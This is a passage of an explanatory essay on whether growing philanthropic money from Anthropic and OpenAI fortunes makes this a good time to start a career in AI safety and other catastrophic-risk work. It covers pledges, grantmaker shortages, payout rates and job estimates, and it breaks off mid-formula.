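# Funding growth in global catastrophic risk organisations and whether it makes this a good time to start a career there

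## What catastrophic risk organisations are and how grants become jobs

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to people across the whole world, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of human control over advanced AI. An existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A small professional field tries to prevent both. Most of its new funding goes to AI safety, which is the technical, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. That funding has grown quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away a large part of their new wealth. People who care about these risks now have to decide whether the growth in funding makes this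 a good time to join the field.

"Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" have no single fixed meanings. Congress defined both in the U.S. Code in 2022, limiting existential risk to human extinction and applying global catastrophic risk to anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, from asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes to emerging technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "existential" more broadly, to include a permanent collapse with survivors, and that is now the usual sense. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, reserves "global catastrophic risk" for events that could change humanity's long-term course for the worse. Some looser definitions would include the Second World War. The definitions matter to job-seekers because funders use them to decide what to fund.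 A group that prepares hospitals for seasonal flu, for example, would probably not qualify, even though its work is valuable.

The field was tiny when that survey came out. Its two largest general organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, each had about $1.1 million a year. Only a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to enter the field. Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

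The organisations differ in what they do and in who pays their staff, which matters just as much to an applicant. Research nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Think tanks such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy work out what governments should do, and advocacy groups such as Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards in the United States, try to persuade governments to act. The University of Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, while the Oxford institute closed in 2024. Training programmes bring in newcomers. MATS pairs them with research mentors in a fellowship (a paid programme lasting some weeks or months), and BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. All of these organisations depend wholly or partly on donations.

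Government institutes and company teams mostly do not depend on grants. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI companies pay their own safety researchers, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. A boom in giving affects these employers indirectly, because richer nonprofits can compete for their staff and grants train people whom governments later hire. Many of those who joined the government institutes had gained their experience in grant-supported fellowships or research programmes, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

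### From a donor's shares to a payroll

An Anthropic engineer who wants to donate company shares to AI safety probably cannot do so yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most shareholders face a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they may not sell, of up to 180 days, and that the seven cofounders face one of up to 365 days. The share price could fall in the meantime, which would reduce the value of the gift. The cofounders can also withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic's stock market filing describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, can give cash without waiting for a lock-up to end.

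Once the shares are free, the engineer may give them to a foundation or put them in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor later recommends grants. The engineer cannot take the money back, but can leave it there for years because these funds have no annual payout requirement. The money may also go to causes other than catastrophic risk. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for global poverty and animal welfare preparing for the same donors. In the same article, Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, warned that spending charitable money well is "not an automatic step". Anthropic's own new charitable fund also has a wide remit, and the example the company gave was the effect of AI on workers.

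Large gifts then usually need a grantmaker, who finds, judges and recommends projects for a donor or foundation to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how long this takes at the biggest funder. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and, if interested, writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time; complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Senior staff then decide, often within a week or two, and a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation carries out legal checks and pays. In 2024 this last stage took a median of 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 40 days for nonprofits abroad, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere.

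Over 99.5% of the grants that senior staff conditionally approve are paid, so an applicant who gets that far is almost certain to receive the money. Most of the risk of not being funded comes earlier, before anyone has looked at the proposal. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". Muehlhauser leads AI grantmaking there and was advertising jobs, so the claim calls for some caution, but 80,000 Hours heard the same complaint from other large funders.

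One commenter under the post questioned why making grants should be so hard. The commenter could name five organisations able to make good use of another $10 million, and said that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, takes on temporary grantmakers who move millions after a month or two of looking. Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can still have a gap in its budget. It may want money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on one, or its uses for more money may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It may also have found good uses for more money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to investigate again, or it may be waiting in the queue. Grantmakers also spend more of their time than before creating organisations from scratch. They pick a gap in the field, search for a founder and help the founder start, which takes far more staff time per dollar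 than answering applications. The disagreement is about whether this slower work produces grants good enough to justify the wait, and neither side offered figures on that.

Grants in the field commonly run for one to three years, and a grantmaker may attach conditions, such as paying for only part of the work or holding back further money until the grantee reaches a milestone. *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives the clearest published terms, but it covers Coefficient Giving's farm animal team, and the funder's AI teams may work differently. The farm animal team's standard grant lasts two years and is based on a two-year budget. The team aims to begin a renewal investigation at least three months before the grant ends. If it decides against renewal, it often pays for one more year at the same annual rate, but doesn't guarantee this. On terms like these, a person who starts work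 six months into a grant has eighteen months of secure salary and spends the last few of those months waiting for a renewal decision.

The director has to consider the organisation's runway, which is how long it can keep paying its staff from the money it holds. For example, a nonprofit with $3 million in the bank and costs of $1.5 million a year has a runway of 24 months. If it hires two people who cost $150,000 a year each, its costs rise to $1.8 million a year and its runway falls to 20 months. A cautious director may prefer to keep a new grant as a reserve rather than hire, and a research group may spend it on computing.

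An organisation needs more than money for a salary to create a job, because somebody has to supervise the new person. Its absorptive capacity is how much new money or how many new staff it can take on in a year without its work getting worse. Management often limits this capacity. Muehlhauser's team has hired several people straight from university who did well, but it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few experienced managers, in which some experienced staff manage others only because nobody else can. A lack of equipment can also limit growth. GiveDirectly, a charity outside this field that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, told Pollard that it had raised investment this year for a supply chain of $15 phones, because it could not pay more people without them.

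The last step is hiring, which can fail even when hundreds of people apply, because few applicants have what the employer wants and those few tend to get several offers.

For a simple grant to an American nonprofit, Coefficient Giving takes roughly two to four months from the start of an investigation to payment. If the engineer's shares become available in mid-May 2027 and a grantmaker starts work immediately, the dollar reaches the nonprofit between July and September, and recruitment takes further time. So a person who applies for jobs in December 2026 is mostly applying for posts funded by older money. The new wealth can still have an effect before it is donated if existing funders spend faster because they expect more money to follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that his organisation might do that.

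### What holds an organisation back, and what one person adds

An organisation is funding-constrained if its main limit is lack of money, and talent-constrained if its main limit is lack of suitable people. A rough test is to ask the director whether another $200,000 or another strong candidate would help more. Answers will differ even between closely connected organisations. Muehlhauser's team is talent-constrained because it has money to give but routinely hires fewer people than it planned. A nonprofit waiting for that team to decide on a grant may be funding-constrained because the team is short of staff. Claims that the whole field is one or the other are therefore somewhat suspect.

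Applicants dispute the word "talent" as well. Another commenter under the post complained that employers plead for more people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then reject qualified candidates for lack of "fit". The commenter argued that an employer who leaves a job unfilled despite having even one qualified applicant is not talent-constrained. The disagreement is partly about terms, since Muehlhauser means people who clear a high bar and the commenter means people who meet the advertised requirements. But an applicant who hears "talent-constrained" and expects an easy search has misunderstood the employer, and the advertisements do little to correct this.

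Counterfactual impact is the difference a person or grant makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Many of them would have entered the field anyway, so BlueDot isn't responsible for all of those careers. If its courses account for a tenth of them, it is responsible for about 100, which is still a lot for a team of seven. The tenth is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

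The same reasoning applies to choosing a job. If the runner-up would have done the work almost as well, the person hired adds only the small difference between their performances, and the comparison should also include what each would have done otherwise. If the post would have stayed empty, the person hired adds nearly everything the post achieves. Timing can matter as much as ability. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and started an organisation with seed money from the funder. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have meant no grant.

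### Three meanings of "a good time"

People who ask whether this is a good time to start a career in the field may be asking any of three things:

1. Is it easier to get a job?
2. Does a person who gets one do more good?
3. Is the career a safe bet for that person?

Whether a job is easier to get depends on the number of vacancies for each suitable applicant. New funding pays for more posts, but news of it also attracts more applicants. How much good a new hire does depends on their counterfactual impact, which may rise if organisations have money but too few staff to use it, and fall if many equally able people arrive at once. Job security depends on the employer's runway, whether funders renew their grants, and how much the experience is worth elsewhere. 80,000 Hours recommends both grantmaking and training work, but warns that experience in either may count for less outside AI safety.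 The answers can differ for the same job. A new nonprofit with a one-year grant might readily hire a graduate, get excellent work from them, and close when the grant runs out.

There are four common positions in this debate. Those who favour entering now argue that funding has grown faster than the number of people able to use it, so a capable newcomer can achieve an unusual amount. Others reply that organisations don't have enough managers and grantmakers to take on newcomers as fast as the money arrives. Some doubt that the money will last, because so much of it depends on promises that donors can revoke and on one company's share price. Others worry about where the money comes from, because donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies will have a large say in which work on the dangers of AI gets done.

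## How much money has arrived, how much is promised and how fast it can be spent

People on every side of this debate agree that funding for AI safety has grown very fast. Donors gave about $9 million to the work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million in 2023. In 2025, the year it became Coefficient Giving, it gave over $400 million, according to a figure it shared with 80,000 Hours but had not published by August 2026. That is growth of about 60% a year from 2017 to 2025, though most of the increase came after 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2017 figure covers every donor while the later ones cover only the largest, and people who add up grants don't agree on what counts as AI safety.

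Coefficient Giving will probably spend less than $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. 80,000 Hours writes that it plans to spend over $1 billion, and because the sentence comes in a passage about AI safety, most readers will assume the money is all for AI. Coefficient's own recruitment post that spring described the sum as around $1 billion "across AI safety and catastrophic biorisk", which fits its overall budget better. Berger expects Coefficient to give away about $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and roughly half of that goes to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else.

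*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives a higher estimate of $1.6 billion for donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, with $1.2 billion from Coefficient and $400 million from everyone else. The $1.2 billion is hard to reconcile with Berger's total, so a range of $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion from all donors seems safer. Even the low end is large compared with past giving, since 80,000 Hours thinks donors had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

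Among the smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mainly the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and runs funds that they can pay into. The Navigation Fund, financed by Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency fortune, increased its grants from $4 million in its first year to over $60 million by 2025, though not all of that was for AI. Individual gifts can be much larger. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins worth $665 million, more than Coefficient's AI safety figure for 2025.

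Governments also pay for some of the work. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Company spending is harder to estimate. Safety teams at four AI companies cost an estimated $32 million a year when Anthropic had about 160 employees. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees, so that figure must be far too low today.

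### Where the new wealth stands

The Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes are many times larger than any of these budgets, but hardly any of the money is available for grants yet. It helps to distinguish money that has been spent from money that is committed to a budget, pledged, or only hoped for.

| Money | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025 | Over $400 million | Spent |
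| Coefficient's 2026 budget for AI and catastrophic biological risks | About $1 billion | Committed |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants over the year from March 2026, all causes | $1 billion | Committed |
| Anthropic cofounders' 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its shares | About $75 billion at the listing valuation | Planned by the company |
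| Rest of the OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion to $220 billion | Owned by a nonprofit, with no timetable for granting it |
| Yearly giving from all this wealth, all causes | $37 billion or more | Hoped for |

The value of the cofounders' pledge of 80% of their wealth has grown fivefold in a year, entirely because investors now value Anthropic more highly. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $3.7 billion for each of the seven cofounders, which makes the pledge worth about $21 billion. By March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, using a company valuation of $380 billion. Pollard reported that it was worth $112 billion at the listing price. It can also fall if investors lower their valuation.

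Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will own the fund outright as a limited liability company, so that the fund can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. American law requires private foundations to pay out a minimum each year, but that rule does not cover ordinary companies, so Anthropic will decide how fast the fund gives, and the $75 billion is a poor guide to next year's grants.

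Employees' gifts may matter more to the field than either of these. Anthropic matches its staff's donations with its own shares. Early employees got a three-to-one match, so one who gives shares worth $1 million moves $4 million to charity. More recent hires get one to one. Olson reports that about half the staff take part. In February the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but donor-advised funds reportedly sold only about $250 million of Anthropic stock in that round. Most of the rest cannot be sold until the lock-up ends in spring 2027.

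OpenAI's charitable money doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, already owns 26% of the company and controls it. The value of that stake is less certain. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts it at about $220 billion, based on a company valuation of $850 billion, while Olson puts it at $130 billion, based on a valuation of $500 billion. Investors had already valued OpenAI at about $850 billion by the spring, so Olson's figure looks out of date.

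The foundation has so far granted very little compared with what it owns. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026). In March it promised $1 billion over the following year, Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. That is a huge increase for a grantmaker, but less than 0.5% of its $220 billion stake. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *$1 billion is not enough* that it should spend tens of billions a year. The announced work includes disease prevention, jobs and help for civil society groups, so only part of the first $1 billion will probably reach organisations that work on catastrophic risk.

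Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, pointed out another weakness in the foundation's promise during a public conversation with Berger in July 2026 (Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*). The foundation could legally meet the promise by putting the $1 billion in a donor-advised fund. Berger doubted it would. He also suspects that the foundation, technically a public charity, will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% of its assets a year. On a $220 billion stake, that would be $11 billion, eleven times the current plan.

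### Checking the $37 billion estimate

Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, supplied the number behind most of the headlines. Her May post calls it napkin math and gives every step:

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's cofounders own 13% of a company worth $900 billion and have pledged 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
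- Anthropic's employees have about $60 billion for charity. Ransohoff started from someone else's estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion at a lower company valuation and scaled it up cautiously.

The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend a tenth of it each year, they give $37 billion a year. In Ransohoff's high case, both companies double in value and donors spend 15% a year, which comes to roughly $100 billion a year. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would add between 6% and 17% to that.

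The Anthropic listing lets us check the first half of the sum. A pledge of $112 billion at 80% means that the cofounders held about $140 billion of shares, or a little over 9% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, rather than the 13% Ransohoff assumed. The pledge had risen by only a quarter since May, while the company's value had risen by two thirds. If the employees' charitable shares kept pace with the company, they would be worth about $100 billion, and the total including the OpenAI Foundation would be around $430 billion. The estimate of total wealth therefore holds up well, even without the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May.

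The employees' part is the least certain of the three. Ransohoff's figure of $60 billion was about 7% of Anthropic. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guesses that staff own 24% of the company and have pledged 65% of that, or almost 16% of Anthropic. At the listing valuation, the two guesses differ by more than $130 billion, which is more than the cofounders' entire pledge.

Spending 10% a year is much harder to defend. Ransohoff chose that rate because foundations pay out an average of 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. But those averages cover money that donors have already handed over, while Anthropic's cofounders still own their shares. Payout rates also vary widely. Seventeen of the 40 largest American foundations paid out less than 5% a year over five years, according to research cited by Arcot (2026). Donor-advised funds don't publish figures for individual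 funds, and Reich noted that some donors empty theirs within a few years while others leave the money there for life.

Reich's own benchmark is much lower. He said that in earlier waves of American fortunes, even the wealthy gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. If the new donors did the same, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year for all causes. But people who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to spend before it happens, and Reich thought the estimate might be radically too low as well as radically too high.

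Others who study or handle donations are similarly split. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic staff, told Pollard that this generation will give sooner. In the same article, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, agreed that AI wealth carries unusual urgency but found that few technology executives had ever "managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little early on, mostly because they are busy. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, would not rely too heavily on Ransohoff's numbers, because billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, an older promise to donate half their wealth, have a poor record of keeping it.

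Bettors in a small play-money market were more pessimistic than Ransohoff. In May 2026, on Manifold's *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?*, they gave a 48% chance that the total by the end of 2030 would be below $3 billion and a 13% chance that it would pass $30 billion. Ransohoff's assumptions for Anthropic alone come to $15 billion a year, which would reach $30 billion in two years. Few people took part and the listing has since removed one large doubt, so the odds deserve little weight. But they show how differently people answer when asked about money donated rather than money intended for donation.

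Berger thinks that 10% "is not a crazy assumption" and has used a round figure of $40 billion a year. That is about five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year, and about as much as the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025. Berger stressed that the range of outcomes is far wider than a single number suggests. The figure also covers every cause, from malaria to universities, and only the part that goes to catastrophic risks is relevant to someone considering this career.

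### What the pledge could pay for: an illustration

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the cofounders keep their pledge in full, the shares stay at the listing price, and they pay out 5% of the total each year, the legal minimum for an American foundation. Suppose also that 30% goes to catastrophic risks and that each job costs an employer $250,000 a year.

$112 billion × 5% = $5.6 billion a year for all causes

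$5.6 billion × 30% = about $1.7 billion a year for catastrophic risks

$1.7 billion ÷ $250,000 = about 6,700 jobs

That would at least double what donors now give to AI safety. But every number in the estimate is uncertain, and because the calculation only multiplies and divides them, an error in any one changes the result by the same factor.

| Change to the illustration | For catastrophic risks each year | Jobs |
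|---|---|---|
| None | $1.7 billion | 6,700 |
| Pay out 1.5% a year | $0.5 billion | 2,000 |
| Pay out 10% a year | $3.4 billion | 13,400 |
| Pay out 20% a year | $6.7 billion | 26,900 |
| Give 21% to catastrophic risks | $1.2 billion | 4,800 |
| Share price halves | $0.8 billion | 3,400 |
| Each job costs $400,000 | $1.7 billion | 4,200 |

The payout rate affects the number of jobs most, because it has the widest plausible range. If Anthropic's donors gave at the average rate for donor-advised funds rather than the rate of earlier rich donors, their money would support thirteen times as many jobs, while halving the share price would only halve the number. So unless the share price collapses, a job-seeker would learn more from news about how quickly these donors are making grants than from news about the share price.

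The 30% is also an assumption, with little to base it on. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* gives a lower guess, that 17% of everything the cofounders own will go to good AI safety work. They have pledged 80% of what they own, so this is about 21% of the pledge, the figure in the table. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the post counts only work that its author thinks well of and leaves out biosecurity and nuclear risk. The cofounders' first known plans don't settle what the share will be either. At least one of them will soon donate to a government savings programme for American children, according to a remark by the US Treasury secretary that Pollard quotes.

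In the same post, the author expects AI safety to receive more from Anthropic's employees than from its cofounders. The author guesses that the cofounders own 10% of the company and that 17% of their holding will go to good AI safety work, which is 1.7% of the company. Employees are assumed to own about a quarter, with 14% of that going to such work (3.5% of the company), and investors two thirds, with 3.5% of that going to it (2.3%). The total is about 7.5% of the company, which at the listing valuation would be more than $110 billion, spread over many years. The author calls these quick guesses and asks readers not to defer to them. Still, an illustration that includes only the cofounders may leave out most of the money.

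The $250,000 cost per job covers taxes, insurance, offices, travel and computing as well as salary. According to tax returns, total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI systems. At those ratios, $250,000 pays for a salary of about $156,000 at the institute and $76,000 at Redwood. Few skilled engineers would accept $76,000, so in technical research the same money would create fewer jobs than in the illustration.

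Donors may also decide that hiring people is not the best use of their money. The LessWrong post argues that AI safety nonprofits need surprisingly little of the coming money and that tens of billions of dollars should go on computing power so that AI systems can do safety research themselves. It estimates that about $7 billion set aside today would fund all AI safety nonprofits until AI surpasses humans. The estimate is based on current spending of $1.5 billion a year, which grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, while well-invested money doubles each year. Each year of spending therefore requires only four fifths as much money set aside today as the year before, and the total is $6.7 billion.

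The $7 billion estimate depends almost entirely on the investment returns. If money grew by a factor of 1.65 a year instead of 2, the same method would give nearly $49 billion. If it grew more slowly than the nonprofits' budgets, no fixed sum could fund them indefinitely. The result is unstable, according to the post itself, and few donors can count on doubling their money every year. Still, the argument for buying computing power does not depend on that figure. If major donors accept the argument, funding could grow enormously while the number of jobs grows much less.

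### Too few people to give the money away

Some of the money is already available, but someone still has to decide where it should go. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker who now leads AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder, counts 30 to 60 people worldwide who seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If donors give $1.6 billion this year, each evaluator would have an average of $27 million to $53 million to allocate. Longview, one of the largest advisers to donors in the field, had six people working on AI grants in November 2025.

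Coefficient's technical safety team has the clearest numbers on what an extra grantmaker adds. The team grew from one grant investigator to three in about a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, so each person moved roughly as much money as before. Hazell reports that the good done per dollar stayed about the same, which suggests the team was not running out of worthwhile projects. Coefficient also admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, and attributed this partly to difficulty hiring senior staff.

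This is decent evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Coefficient hired people because it had decided to spend more, so staff and spending would have risen together even if a smaller team could have granted most of the money. Coefficient was also judging the quality of its own grants, only about a year after making them, in a field where results are hard to measure. The figures show that three people can find $140 million of projects they believe in, but nobody has yet tested whether thirty could find $1.4 billion's worth.

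The extra $1.7 billion a year in the illustration would require about 36 more grantmakers if each moved as much money as those on the technical team do. That is roughly the size of the whole existing profession. Coefficient's recruitment post gives an average of over $10 million a year per grantmaker, and at $10 million each the field would need about 170 more. Muehlhauser expects new recruits to the funder's AI work to move over $30 million each in their first year. The spring hiring round was for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists.

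New funders hire grantmakers from the same small pool as existing ones, so they don't automatically add to the supply. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease. Training replacements takes time. 80,000 Hours warns that even junior posts are hard to get, since funders want people who already know the field and can be trusted with millions of dollars. Most people will need another job in AI safety first.

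One way to deal with the shortage of people to investigate grants is to make larger grants. Redwood Research received $36.6 million from Coefficient in a single grant in November 2025, according to The Next Web. That is four times what all donors gave to AI safety in 2017, and investigating it did not take four times as many people. A few more grants of that size would distribute a lot of money, but they would go to organisations that funders already know, while the shortage most affects new and small groups.

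Many of the new donors will also need outside grantmakers. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, finish giving within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, and he thinks they can usually have only two of the three. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient can let them have all three. But Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient's advice, because about half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions, and some of the other donors will ignore Coefficient. More of the rest will move quickly if independent advisers appear before the donors get used to leaving it in their accounts.

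### AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk

"Global catastrophic risk" covers three quite different job markets, and most of the funding growth is in one of them, AI safety. Donors give AI safety more than a billion dollars a year, and over half of that comes from a single source. Most of the new fortunes belong to people who work on AI.

Philanthropists give something like $1 billion a year to biosecurity, according to 80,000 Hours, but only a small fraction goes to preventing the kind of pathogen that could threaten humanity as a whole. Much of the field concerns ordinary outbreaks. Coefficient is an exception. Part of its $1 billion for 2026 goes to catastrophic biological risks such as mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Its spring hiring round included jobs on the biosecurity team, so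 there is some growth in this area, but on a much smaller scale than in AI.

Total annual donor funding for nuclear security fell from about $50 million to $30 million after the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, decided in 2020 to leave it. On these figures, AI safety now gets at least forty times as much from donors. Defence and foreign ministries spend far more on nuclear matters than donors do, but they are unlikely to pay outsiders to lobby them or criticise their policies.

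People in the field disagree about why the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear funding. It had bet heavily on reducing the world's use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and the timing was bad because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Outside evaluators could see no clear path from the strategy to its long-term goals. Some observers concluded that nuclear work gives donors poor value and that clearing out the field might even help. Others replied that the evaluators had assessed only that strategy, and that MacArthur's departure had more to do with its internal politics and changing priorities. If they are right, the collapse in funding is weak evidence about whether the work is worth doing.

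No other donor filled the gap. Longview hired an experienced nuclear grantmaker, Carl Robichaud, and expected about $10 million a year from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for new grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity. Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023, and the field could no longer employ all the people with decades of experience in nuclear policy.

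## The case for entering now

The argument that new funding makes this a good time to join the field is more than a decade old. Muehlhauser, now at Coefficient Giving, made it in late 2015 in *If you’re an “AI safety lurker,” now would be a good time*, a post for people who followed AI safety without working on it. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, republished it. Muehlhauser wrote that new funding had created jobs at Oxford and would soon create more at Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley. He expected strong candidates to be hard to find because no university had a graduate programme in long-term AI safety. Oxford had already advertised one job a second time after finding nobody suitable the first time.

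The sums were small by today's standards but large for the field at the time. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). That was about five times the combined annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. In December 2015, MIRI's newsletter reported a new $15 million centre on AI's long-term effects, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cambridge was setting it up with the other three universities on Muehlhauser's list, so the $15 million was probably part of the money behind the post.

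The funding paid for only a handful of jobs, and they weren't lucrative. *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute* (Dewey, 2015) advertised a single Oxford fellowship in AI safety at £30,434 to £37,394 a year. In December the same institute was looking for four more researchers (Conn, 2015, *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*).

Cambridge had found recruiting easier a few months earlier. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was hiring four researchers for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described the applicants in the comments on the centre's advertisement, *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (2015). Many people had applied, and the supply of excellent candidates was "deep enough on this occasion, but could have been deeper". The panel had turned down several people who would have looked excellent at most other times. He still wouldn't say that the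 field had enough talent, because one hiring round was too little data and both centres had more posts coming that would shrink the pool.

These accounts are compatible. Cambridge's advertisement was open to economists, philosophers, conservation scientists and others whom universities train in large numbers, while Oxford's fellowship was for AI safety, which universities did not yet teach. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also worked unusually hard to find people, writing to ten or twenty leading departments in each relevant field and following chains of contacts into specialist centres. The top ten candidates came in roughly equal numbers from people already concerned with existential risk, from ordinary academic advertising and from this specialist outreach. Everyone hired was new to the subject. So an employer willing to look outside the field could fill its posts in 2015, at least when the work didn't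 need very rare skills.

### The argument today

*Preparing for a Flush Future* (Anschell, 2026) makes the most direct recent case for entering now. Anschell helps run a university group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and wrote the post for that movement. Anschell calls this "a great time" to move into direct work, meaning a job on the problem itself, expects more such jobs to open, and plans to tell students that there may be many more by the time they graduate. When the post came out in February, investors were rumoured to value Anthropic at $350 billion. The listing price was more than four times that, so the fortunes Anschell had in mind have grown, although most of the money still can't be spent.

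80,000 Hours also expects many more jobs. It calculates that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level, a much weaker assumption than Ransohoff's $37 billion a year.

Anschell's second argument is that people who join a cause before most of its money arrives may later have the experience to fill senior jobs that would otherwise go unfilled. This worked out well for anyone who joined in 2015 and stayed, because almost all of the thousand or more people in the field by 2025 had arrived later. New entrants start behind that thousand. But if the field has about 1,500 people today and the Anthropic cofounders' pledge one day paid for 6,700 more jobs, as in the illustration above, someone who joins now would have been there longer than about four fifths of the eventual workforce. That would still be a considerable advantage, though it matters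 less to people who expect AI to be doing most of the important work before they have built up much experience.

Anschell thinks that founding an organisation or piloting a project may be especially valuable, because later donors will need places to send large sums. Founders can already get backing, and some grantmakers suggest projects themselves. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) start one on practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Some of the field's main organisations also began very cheaply. MATS, for example, started as a part-time project run by Stanford students, according to Gertler's career guide for 80,000 Hours, *Building the field of AI safety*.

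However, a founder who starts today takes a larger risk than a new employee. The first grant has to come from funders who already have cash, and the organisation then has to last until the new donors begin giving. A founder is therefore better off starting with a small pilot that can grow quickly than with a large organisation that depends on a second grant arriving on time.

### How more money changes the value of one more worker

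The economic reasoning behind all this is that money and staff are complements, which means that each is more useful when there is more of the other. A researcher who can buy computing time and pay an assistant usually gets more done than one who can't. Economists often describe this with a simple formula:

output = √(money × staff)

Doubling both money and staff doubles output, while doubling only one of them raises it by 41%. The value of one more worker is the rate at which output rises as staff are added:

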